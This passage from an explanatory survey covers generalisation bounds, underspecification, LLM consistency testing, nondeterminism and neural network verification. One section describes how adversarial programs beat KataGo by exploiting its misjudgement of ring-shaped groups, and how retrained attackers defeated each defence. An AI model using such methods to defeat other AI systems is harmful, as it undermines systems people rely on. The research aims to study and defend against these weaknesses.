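where *C* is roughly *L* ln 2 divided by the number of training tokens, *V* is the size of the vocabulary and Σ reflects how much the loss varies. They report codes of about 1 bit per weight for models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that makes best use of a fixed computing budget. That gives *C* ≈ 0.035. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the gap comes to about 0.64 plus the term in Σ. Storing each weight in 4 bits, the basis of the previous best bounds, would give about 2.0 plus a larger Σ term, even if the rounding cost no accuracy. Guessing uniformly among all the tokens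 would score 10.8, so both bounds are informative, and the newer one is much tighter.

The newer bound also tightens as models grow, because the number of bits per weight falls. It is now a serious explanation of why large language models generalise at all.

Work in 2026 extended the method to other kinds of training. For a model trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method can take the earlier weights as given, so the code only has to describe how that training changed them. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies the method to models that grade other models' outputs.

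Each of these results bounds an expected loss over a stated distribution. For a language model, this loss measures how well the model predicts text like its training text, which includes errors, insults and bad advice. A model can predict such text very well and still give dangerous answers. As with the comparator on the pressure vessel, a small average can also hide rare disasters. An extra loss of 10 on one token in a million raises the average by only 0.00001. Users also don't draw their prompts from the training set. Finally, the loss doesn't specify any kind of output that must not occur, as a safety property would.

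### Same score, different rule

A training procedure can return many models that do equally well on test data but behave differently elsewhere, as in the two-weight example. D'Amour and colleagues called this "underspecification" in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. On ordinary test images, the copies had accuracies near 76 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On pixelated images, the standard deviation was more than twenty times as large. They found the same pattern in models that diagnose eye disease when the photographs came from a type of camera missing from the training data.

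A language experiment from the same period makes the disagreement easier to interpret. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the standard test. But their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second. Some copies had apparently learned that sentences with the same words mean the same thing, a rule that is usually right in the training data.

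Later work has studied what leads a network to learn one rule rather than another. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. A network could learn to move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or to move the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules give the same question for "The dog can sleep", but only the second works for "The dog that has barked can sleep". The mix of sentences in the training data determined which rule the networks learned, though with some mixes the rule varied between random seeds.

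An ordinary test set can't show which rule a network has learned, because it comes from the same source as the training data, where the rival rules agree. Someone has to think of an input for which the rules give different answers. This is easier when people can state the intended rule, as they can for forming questions in English or capturing stones in the board game Go.

### Go and the groups that form a ring

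In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A group with no liberties left is captured. A programmer can code this rule in a few lines. The program starts from one stone, marks it, moves to each unmarked neighbour of the same colour, and counts the empty points on the way. Marking the stones keeps the program from looping endlessly when a group closes into a ring. Predicting whether a group will survive skilled play is much harder, but part of that question also has an exact solution. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) notes that an algorithm Benson published in 1976 identifies groups that are unconditionally safe, meaning they survive even if their owner never defends them.

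KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by playing millions of games against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and even a modest amount of search makes it better than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. Their attacker could query KataGo's network but not see its weights.

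The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule in ordinary code that prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The trick stopped working, and KataGo played almost as well as before.

The researchers trained the attacker again, and it found a different weakness. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring of KataGo stones around them. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a summary by the same research group, KataGo misses many chances to save the ring and still estimates a high chance of winning well after the position is lost. The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It is otherwise a poor player and loses to amateurs, although KataGo beats professionals. Human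 experts have learned and used the same strategy.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two new ones. One alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Every defended program lost to a newly trained attacker that used rings. One figure in the table, the 27 percent, comes from *Beyond the Board*, the group's own account of the work.

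| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, with the passing rule | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022 network | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023 network, practised on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 network, practised on rings | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 network, more practice on rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
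| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 positions per move. The rows don't rank the defences fairly, because the attackers had different amounts of training and a lower figure may only mean a weaker attacker. Still, the defences helped. The program that went through nine rounds could reliably beat the earlier attackers, and one new attacker that won 81 percent of games against it at 512 positions per move won only 4 percent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, but that a new attacker trained with a fraction of the victim's compute can find another attack. The new rings look much like the old ones to a human and are no harder to handle.

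KataGo's developer gave a likely explanation in a comment on the essay *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. A network could estimate liberties by passing counts between neighbouring stones. This shortcut could fail on a ring, where the counts can travel all the way round and return to where they began. But large rings in danger hardly ever occur, so the shortcut would work in more than 99.9 percent of games, and self-play would do little to replace it with a better method. The vision transformer's defeat suggests that the convolutional design is not the cause, which makes self-play training a likely one.

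Training on rings hasn't fixed the shortcut because rings differ in size, what they enclose and how many liberties each side has, and the networks seem to learn these cases separately. In the same research, an attacker that didn't use rings beat the December 2023 network at 512 positions per move in 91 percent of games. It induced the network to give away two stones, and the rule against repeating earlier positions then prevented the network from recapturing.

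Since those tests, KataGo has moved to transformer networks. According to its training site, the first official release with them came in July 2026, and self-play switched to them soon after. The new networks are stronger and more efficient, but the site lists no trials against ring attacks. The 2024 result gives little reason to expect that the new architecture alone has removed the weakness.

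## Measuring how consistent a trained model is

The rules of Go determine who has won a game, so the researchers attacking KataGo could use them as a test oracle and count its failures automatically. Many tasks that people give language models, such as choosing the better of two essays, have no easy way to check whether an output is right. People can label a few hundred outputs by hand, but not a few million. Software engineers call the lack of an easy check the oracle problem.

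### Testing without knowing the right answer

In 1998, T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed a way round the problem, which *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) illustrates with squaring. Negating a number should not change its square. A tester who doesn't know the square of 7,919 can therefore run the program on 7,919 and −7,919, and report a fault if the results differ. A known relation of this kind, between the outputs for related inputs, is a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as

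*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ)),

where *f* is the system under test. Whenever the inputs stand in the relation *R*ᵢ, the outputs must stand in the relation *R*ₒ. In the comparator's swap test, *R*ᵢ means that the second input is the first with its two items exchanged, and *R*ₒ means that the answer flips. The same test works for essays, and one relation can check any number of automatically generated pairs.

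For language models, a common relation is that a paraphrase should get the same answer. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from earlier work and ran 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, in about 561,000 tests. The models violated the relation being tested in 18 percent of the tests. But when the researchers examined 937 violations by hand, only about 60 percent were real faults. Most of the false alarms came from limits of the method, since rewriting a sentence can change what it means. For example, "My car has four wheels" implies that the speaker owns a car, but if a program replaces "car" with "vehicle" in that sentence, the implication fails and a model is right to change its answer.

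In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by rewriting each sentence's logical formula first. They start from puzzles that come with these formulas, apply a law that preserves a formula's meaning, and translate the result back into English. For example, the law of contraposition turns "All birds can fly" into "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". If Tweety is a bird, both versions imply that Tweety can fly.

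Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, changed their answers on 21 to 29 percent of 3,091 such pairs. Reorganising the premises, for example by reordering or repeating them, had the least effect, changing 16 percent of answers on average. Replacing meaningful words with abstract symbols changed 33 percent of answers, and rewriting the conclusion changed 34 percent. One of these rewrites only added "or five times five equals one". The researchers audited 360 violations and found five false alarms, but people checked only the 54 that another model had flagged as doubtful.

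Consistent answers can all be wrong, as with the comparator that scores every number by its negative and passes every swap test. Zhou and colleagues could measure how often this happens because their puzzles came with correct answers. GPT-5.2 answered both versions correctly in 57 percent of pairs, gave inconsistent answers in 27 percent, and gave the same wrong answer twice in 16 percent. The metamorphic test therefore detected about 62 percent of the pairs that contained an error. Across all models and prompt styles, between 10 and 29 percent of pairs were consistently wrong.

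Stability is still some evidence of correctness. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) put an irrelevant sentence before each question, such as a remark about tourists visiting a castle, and measured how much the model's answers shifted. Given one arithmetic problem that a model got right and one that it got wrong, its answers were more stable on the one it got right about 92 percent of the time. On high-school statistics the figure was 60 percent, where chance would give 50. How far to trust a stable answer therefore depends on the subject, and finding that out requires a way to check which answers are correct.

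### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

When testers do know the right answer, they can measure how reliably a model finds it. The measure pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* tries is right, and pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* are right. If every try succeeds independently with probability *p*, these are 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and *p*^*k*. In practice *p* is unknown, so testers run the model *n* times, count the *c* correct answers, and ask what would happen if they picked *k* of those runs at random:

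pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, which is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. If a model is right on five runs out of six, its pass@1 is 83 percent, its pass@4 is 100 percent, and its pass^4 is 5/15, or 33 percent. Pass@*k* is the useful measure when one success is enough, as in a search for a proof that a computer can check. A guard on a pressure vessel has to be right every time, so the useful measure for it is pass^*k*.

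Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured both in *Humanity's First Exam*, using questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 136 families of four questions, each with an original and three variants that change surface details. The researchers ran 18 models six times on each of the 544 questions.

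The researchers chose questions that made models fail. An original qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and each variant had to make at least one of seven models fail. Four people then attempted each original without tools, and the researchers kept the families where at least three of them succeeded. After a further check for ambiguity, 136 of 315 families remained. People answered 80.3 percent of all 315 originals correctly and 90.8 percent of the remaining ones, a score raised by the selection. The human participants did not attempt the variants or repeat any question, so there is no human score for answering a whole family reliably.

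The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. The strictest score is the probability that a model gets all sixteen answers in a family right, with four tries at each of the family's four questions. The five models averaged 85.8 percent on that score.

This is a large drop, but much smaller than independent errors would produce. If each try independently had a 97 percent chance of success, all sixteen would succeed only 0.97¹⁶ = 61 percent of the time. The errors must therefore cluster. The table compares the measured scores with two calculations from the published figures. The first treats all sixteen tries as independent. The second uses each model's measured pass^4 on single questions and treats only the four questions as independent.

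| Model | Right on one try | All sixteen right, if tries were independent | All sixteen right, if questions were independent | All sixteen right, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 81% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |

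The second calculation comes close to the measured scores, so the errors cluster on particular questions and only slightly on families. GPT-6.2 Astra fails about a dozen of the 544 questions nearly every time and gets nearly all the others right every time. A model that fails one question usually succeeds on close variants of it. Different models also tend to fail the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. There were 78 failures in 108 runs on that variant, and 11 on the other three questions combined. The researchers had checked that family and found nothing ambiguous in it.

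Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six runs. Asking again and taking a majority vote can't fix those failures, but it might fix some of the other half, where a model was right on some runs and wrong on others.

More reasoning before the answer helps with some questions. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score for whole families from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67 to 70 percent on questions about what an image shows. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers. (None of these figures estimates how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the researchers picked questions that models find hard.)

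### Negation and contraposition

The variants in *Humanity's First Exam* were about as hard as the originals, but some rewrites are harder because they add logical steps. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four rewrites. One base question is "Is it true that cats are mammals?", and one of its rewrites asks whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals. A family counts as consistent only if the model gets all five questions right.

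GPT-5.4 answered 98.9 percent of the base questions correctly, but only 86.6 percent of its families were consistent. If the rewrites had been as easy as the base questions and the errors had been independent, about 95 percent of its families would have been consistent. GPT-5.4-mini had the same accuracy on base questions, but only 60.3 percent of its families were consistent.

Consistency varied widely with the kind of rewrite. GPT-5.4-mini got both the base question and its rewrite right 98.7 percent of the time when the rewrite used the passive voice, 84.6 percent when it used a double negative, and 72.4 percent when it used contraposition. The larger GPT-5.4 did worst on stacked negatives, where it was consistent on only half of the families.

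Reasoning improved some results but not others. The best result, 96.9 percent, came from o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering. Changing the reasoning setting from off to high raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency from 60.3 to 85.4 percent. The same change left GPT-5.4's overall consistency at 86.6 percent. Its consistency on stacked negatives rose from 50 to 94 percent, but on questions about "all" and "some" it fell from 92 to 20 percent, because the model answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of those 250 questions. Instructing the models to think step by step made almost no difference. The questions come from templates and have short fixed answers, so the size of these effects in ordinary conversation is unknown.

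### Preferences that form a cycle

A judge that prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A* has no consistent ranking of the three. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested models that compare long answers to the same question and found such cycles in 4.7 percent of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5.

If a model has one underlying ranking and sometimes misreports it, asking each question many times and taking the majority answer should remove the cycles. But Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, studied repeated comparisons by seven models on four tasks and found inconsistencies that no single ranking with noise could explain. A mixture of several rankings, each internally consistent, often fitted the comparisons better.

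A mixture of rankings can produce a cycle. Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often: *A*, *B*, *C*; then *B*, *C*, *A*; and then *C*, *A*, *B*. Two-thirds of the time each, it prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C*, and *C* to *A*. Asking more often makes the cycle clearer but doesn't remove it, so anyone who wants a single ranking from such a model has to supply it themselves.

### Larger models and consistency

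Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, found that some kinds of consistency fall as models grow. They studied models trained only to predict text and examined the probabilities the models gave to the next word. A model that supports "A Golden Retriever is a dog" should also support "A Golden Retriever is a mammal". The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million weights, passed this kind of test 80 percent of the time, and the 12-billion-weight version 45 percent. On transitivity, which adds the premise that every dog is a mammal, the pass rate fell from 81 to 40 percent. Llama and Qwen models also did worse on both tests as they grew.

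The scoring rule suggests a partial explanation. Let *p* be the adjusted probability of "dog" and *q* that of "mammal". The implication fails only if the first statement holds and the second doesn't, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*) when the two are treated as independent. A model passes if this is below 1/4, its value when both statements have even odds. Any model that gives "dog" a probability below 1/4 therefore passes, whatever probability it gives "mammal". A small model can do well because it hasn't learned what a Golden Retriever is. Larger models tended to put more probability on the specific word than on the general one, which lowers their score. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. Models of every size did badly on negation, passing 16 to 23 percent of the tests.

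Larger models are mostly more consistent across paraphrases. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, asked each multiple-choice question in three wordings and measured how much a model's accuracy varied among them. On general knowledge, the average standard deviation fell from 0.22 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to about 0.10 for the 405-billion-weight version. This comparison is biased against the small model, because Choi kept only questions that model had answered inconsistently. But larger Mistral and Qwen models were also more consistent than smaller ones on these questions. On mathematics, the smaller Qwen model was more consistent than the larger one.

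### What engineering can remove

A model can give different answers for four reasons: random sampling, rounding in the computer's arithmetic, sensitivity to wording, and the lack of any logical link between its answers. Engineers can remove the first two causes.

Sampling makes outputs vary because a language model gives a probability for every possible next token, and software then picks one, usually at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), almost every run at a temperature of 0.7 produced a new text. At zero, about 24 percent of GPT-4o-mini's outputs were still distinct when the input was identical, and 57 percent were when the wording varied. A tester who had not repeated identical inputs would have attributed all of the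 57 percent to wording. These figures count differences in text, and two different texts can contain the same answer.

Users can't always turn sampling off. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that, for reasoning models, OpenAI's interface rejected the temperature setting for GPT-5.5, while DeepSeek's accepted the setting but ignored it. The company that runs a model can still remove the randomness.

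Rounding can change a model's answer even at temperature zero. Computers round each intermediate result, so the order of an addition can change the total. In BF16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives 1.0078, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives 1. Such differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" had a probability of 50 percent and "have" 44 percent in one run, but "have" was ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point in another. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too.

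Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. When they used 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero.

A service can give different answers on the same hardware because its batch size changes with the number of people using it, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits this finding to Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, who published it in 2025. One remedy is to rewrite the arithmetic so that the order never depends on the batch, but this makes the system slower. *LLM-42* (2026) instead generates text at full speed and, only for requests that need reproducible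 answers, checks it and redoes any part that fails. *CoRun* (2026) pads the batches to a fixed shape, and was faster than LLM-42 when every request needed reproducibility. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem", which is reasonable because several methods work.

Customers will struggle to confirm that a provider has solved it. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) sent 70 prompts to commercial services five times a day on two days. Five identical answers rule out only a chance of change above 45 percent per run, because a service with a 45 percent chance would still give five unchanged answers about 5 percent of the time (0.55⁵).

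A reproducible model can still contradict itself when a question is reworded, since a paraphrase is a different input. When engineers can list the related inputs, they can use code outside the model to enforce a relation between the outputs, for instance by running both orders of a pair and combining the results. They can't list every way of asking a question, and training on paraphrases makes contradictions rarer but doesn't rule them out.

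## Proving properties of a trained network

Once training ends, a network is a fixed mathematical function with known weights. Programs called verifiers use these weights to try to determine whether the function meets some condition on an entire set of inputs, including inputs that nobody has tested.

### Verification queries

A verification query consists of a network, a set of inputs, and a condition that the output must meet for every input in the set. The verifier can return a proof that the condition holds or a counterexample, which is an input that breaks it. It can also run out of time and return neither.

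For the comparator that guards the pressure vessel, the set could be all pairs of numbers between 1 and 100 where the first is larger by at least 1. The condition is that the network scores "first" above "second". Random examples could miss the ten pairs that the earlier flawed comparator got wrong. A verifier with enough time would find one of them, because it cannot prove a false property.

The swap property is harder to write as a query because it compares the network's outputs on two inputs. The standard query language could not express such a comparison until its second version came out in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that competitors adopted the new version quickly.

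### Small changes to an image

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make image classifiers give wrong answers by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Such a change is an adversarial perturbation. The most common verification query asks whether any perturbation up to a given size can change a network's answer on one particular image. If none can, the network is locally robust there. For an image *x* and a limit ε, the property is

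if |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value *i*, then the network gives *x*′ the same label as *x*.

Even a tiny ε allows too many images to test. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each usually stored as a whole number from 0 to 255. If each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3^3072 possible images, or about 10^1465.

Local robustness is popular partly because researchers can state it without defining what a cat looks like. Like a metamorphic relation, it only requires related inputs to get the same output, so a network can be robust on an image it labels incorrectly. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and on which a verifier has proved it robust.

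### Aircraft that must not collide

Some networks have requirements that engineers can write down directly. The best-known examples are the 45 networks of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs describing the positions and motion of two aircraft, 300 neurons in six layers, and five outputs, one for each advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest output.

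Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks in 2017. One of them requires that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 queries. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved that the property held in 139 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47.

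A new set of 50 queries in the same competition tested whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that an output moves in only one direction as an input increases. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50. Like the trained comparator, the networks performed well on their main task but lacked a simple logical property.

### Bounding the output

Verifiers rely on bounds because they can't run a network on every input. A network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, shows how this works:

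*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

ReLU, the most common building block in these networks, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The property to prove is *y* ≤ 1.5. It is true because the network computes the distance between the two numbers, so *y* never exceeds 1.

The simplest method passes intervals through the network. Both inputs lie in [0, 1], so both differences lie in [−1, 1] and each ReLU's output lies in [0, 1]. Adding the two outputs gives *y* ≤ 2, which isn't enough to prove the property. It isn't a counterexample either, because one difference is the negative of the other, so no input makes both ReLUs output 1. The intervals don't record this relationship.

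Splitting the problem into two cases recovers this fact. If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1, so *y* ≤ 1. If *x*₁ < *x*₂, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1, so again *y* ≤ 1. These cases cover every input, so the property holds.

Linear bound propagation gets the same result without splitting, by tracking how each quantity depends on the inputs. When a ReLU's input *z* lies between −1 and 1, its output is never above the line (*z* + 1)/2. The two ReLUs in the example have inputs *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁, so they output at most (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 and (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2. The *x*₁ and *x*₂ terms cancel when we add these bounds, leaving *y* ≤ 1.

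But these lines are loose around *z* = 0, where each allows an output of 1/2 when the true output is 0. The network also satisfies *y* ≤ *x*₁ + *x*₂, but the linear bound can't prove it, because at (0, 0) it only gives *y* ≤ 1 and the property requires *y* ≤ 0. Splitting on the sign of *z* helps again. When *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the network computes exactly *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is no more than *x*₁ + *x*₂, and the other case is similar.

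Leading verifiers combine the two ideas in a procedure called branch and bound:

1. Search for a counterexample, usually by following the gradient towards a violation.
2. Compute linear bounds on the output. If they prove the property, stop.
3. Otherwise, choose a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, and split the problem into those two cases.
4. Repeat for each case until every case has a proof, one yields a counterexample, or time runs out.

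For a network with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, a verifier can instead split the input ranges. In the small example, halving both ranges gives four boxes, and the verifier can prove *y* ≤ 1 in each using plain intervals.

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) covers intervals and more precise shapes called zonotopes and polyhedra, which track some of the relations between quantities. It says that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" when their bounds are too loose, but that they work well in practice.

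### Why some queries are hard

Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs could need 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Usually most ReLUs stay on or off throughout a small input set, so the verifier never has to split on them. But Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every query could also be used to solve a large family of other hard problems quickly.

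One of those problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "*x*₁ or not *x*₂ or *x*₃". We can turn it into a question about a network by making each variable an input between 0 and 1. Each clause gets one unit, which for the clause above computes ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁ − *x*₃). With inputs of 0 and 1, this is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it equals 1 only when every clause is true.

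Inputs such as 0.5 would break the encoding. To exclude them, the network also computes ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1) for each variable, which is 0 when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these terms. The formula then has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that could answer every such query in polynomial time could also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which nobody knows how to do.

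A proposed counterexample is easy to check. Once we fix which ReLUs are on, the network is linear, and standard methods quickly determine whether any input fits that pattern and breaks the property. Since the problem is also NP-hard, it is NP-complete.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many individual queries are manageable. The 2026 competition included 100 queries built from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all.

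### What verifiers can do in 2026

Thirteen tools appear in the results of the 2026 competition. The organisers ran each one on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150. When two tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to supply a valid counterexample. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark (a set of related queries) scored 100.

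The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of those queries come from one benchmark of very small networks, and without that benchmark, α,β-CROWN settled 91 percent. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It settled 3,108 queries and gave no wrong answers, while the winner gave one.

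These are the winner's results on eight of the 24 benchmarks in the main track:

| Benchmark | Weights per network | Queries | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| 3-SAT formulas | 100–35,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
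| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a query is to prove. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet the winner proved all 18 of the VGG16 queries, which range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 values in the image. Difficulty depends mostly on how many ReLUs the allowed changes leave undecided, and changing one pixel leaves few. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) wrote in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that verifiers could handle either few neurons or few changing inputs. The VGG16 results are clear progress, though they cover only 18 queries.

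The vision transformers are tiny by comparison, with two or three layers, and they classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. Their designers made them shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard component, so that verifiers could handle them. Attention, the central operation in a transformer, is hard to verify because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and straight lines approximate such products poorly.

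The benchmark includes only images on which an attack had failed and a basic verifier had found no proof, so the winner's result of 123 out of 200 understates its success on ordinary images. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but this is suspect because the benchmark contains almost no known counterexamples that could expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

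The sentence benchmark uses generated rewordings of questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and of requests for medical advice. A language model converts each version of a sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the benchmark takes the smallest box that contains those lists. The query is whether a small classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

A proof covers all the generated rewordings and any others that fall inside the box. A new rewording may fall outside it, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that does the conversion. Many points in the box may correspond to no sentence, so the 662 counterexamples don't show that the classifier fails on 662 real sentences.

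Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, for instance by adding the verifier's bounds to the training loss. One benchmark used this method to build photograph classifiers that its designer calls state-of-the-art in certified robustness. The figures below come from the verifier α,β-CROWN, which was allowed 1,000 seconds per image. The two networks in each pair share a design, but the second is wider.

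| Images and allowed change per value | Correct on ordinary images | Correct and proved robust | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 10 classes, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 10 classes, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 10 classes, 8/255, wider network | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| 200 classes, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| 200 classes, 1/255, wider network | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

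Ordinary networks classify more than 95 percent of the ten-class images correctly, so provably robust networks are still much less accurate. At 2/255, the wider network is more accurate but has a lower certified score, perhaps only because the verifier timed out on it more than twice as often.

More computing power should help with some of this. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports that standard verifiers must fit all of a network's weights and bounds into the memory of one graphics processor. It adapts two methods from large-model training to spread the work over several processors. Interest in the field is also growing. The previous year's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), listed eight teams and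 16 main benchmarks.

### Proofs about real numbers and computers that round

A verifier is a program, so it can contain errors. One 2026 benchmark tests for them by hiding counterexamples that standard searches are unlikely to find. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth overall, gave eight wrong answers on this benchmark, and the winner gave its only wrong answer on it. Ladner and colleagues would like every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check, as some research tools already do.

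Even a correct verifier may prove a property of a slightly different function from the one that runs. Most proofs treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs it rounds its results. Rounding is unlikely to matter if the proof shows that a score stays below its limit by a wide margin, but if the margin is a billionth, the deployed network may exceed the limit on an input that the proof covers.

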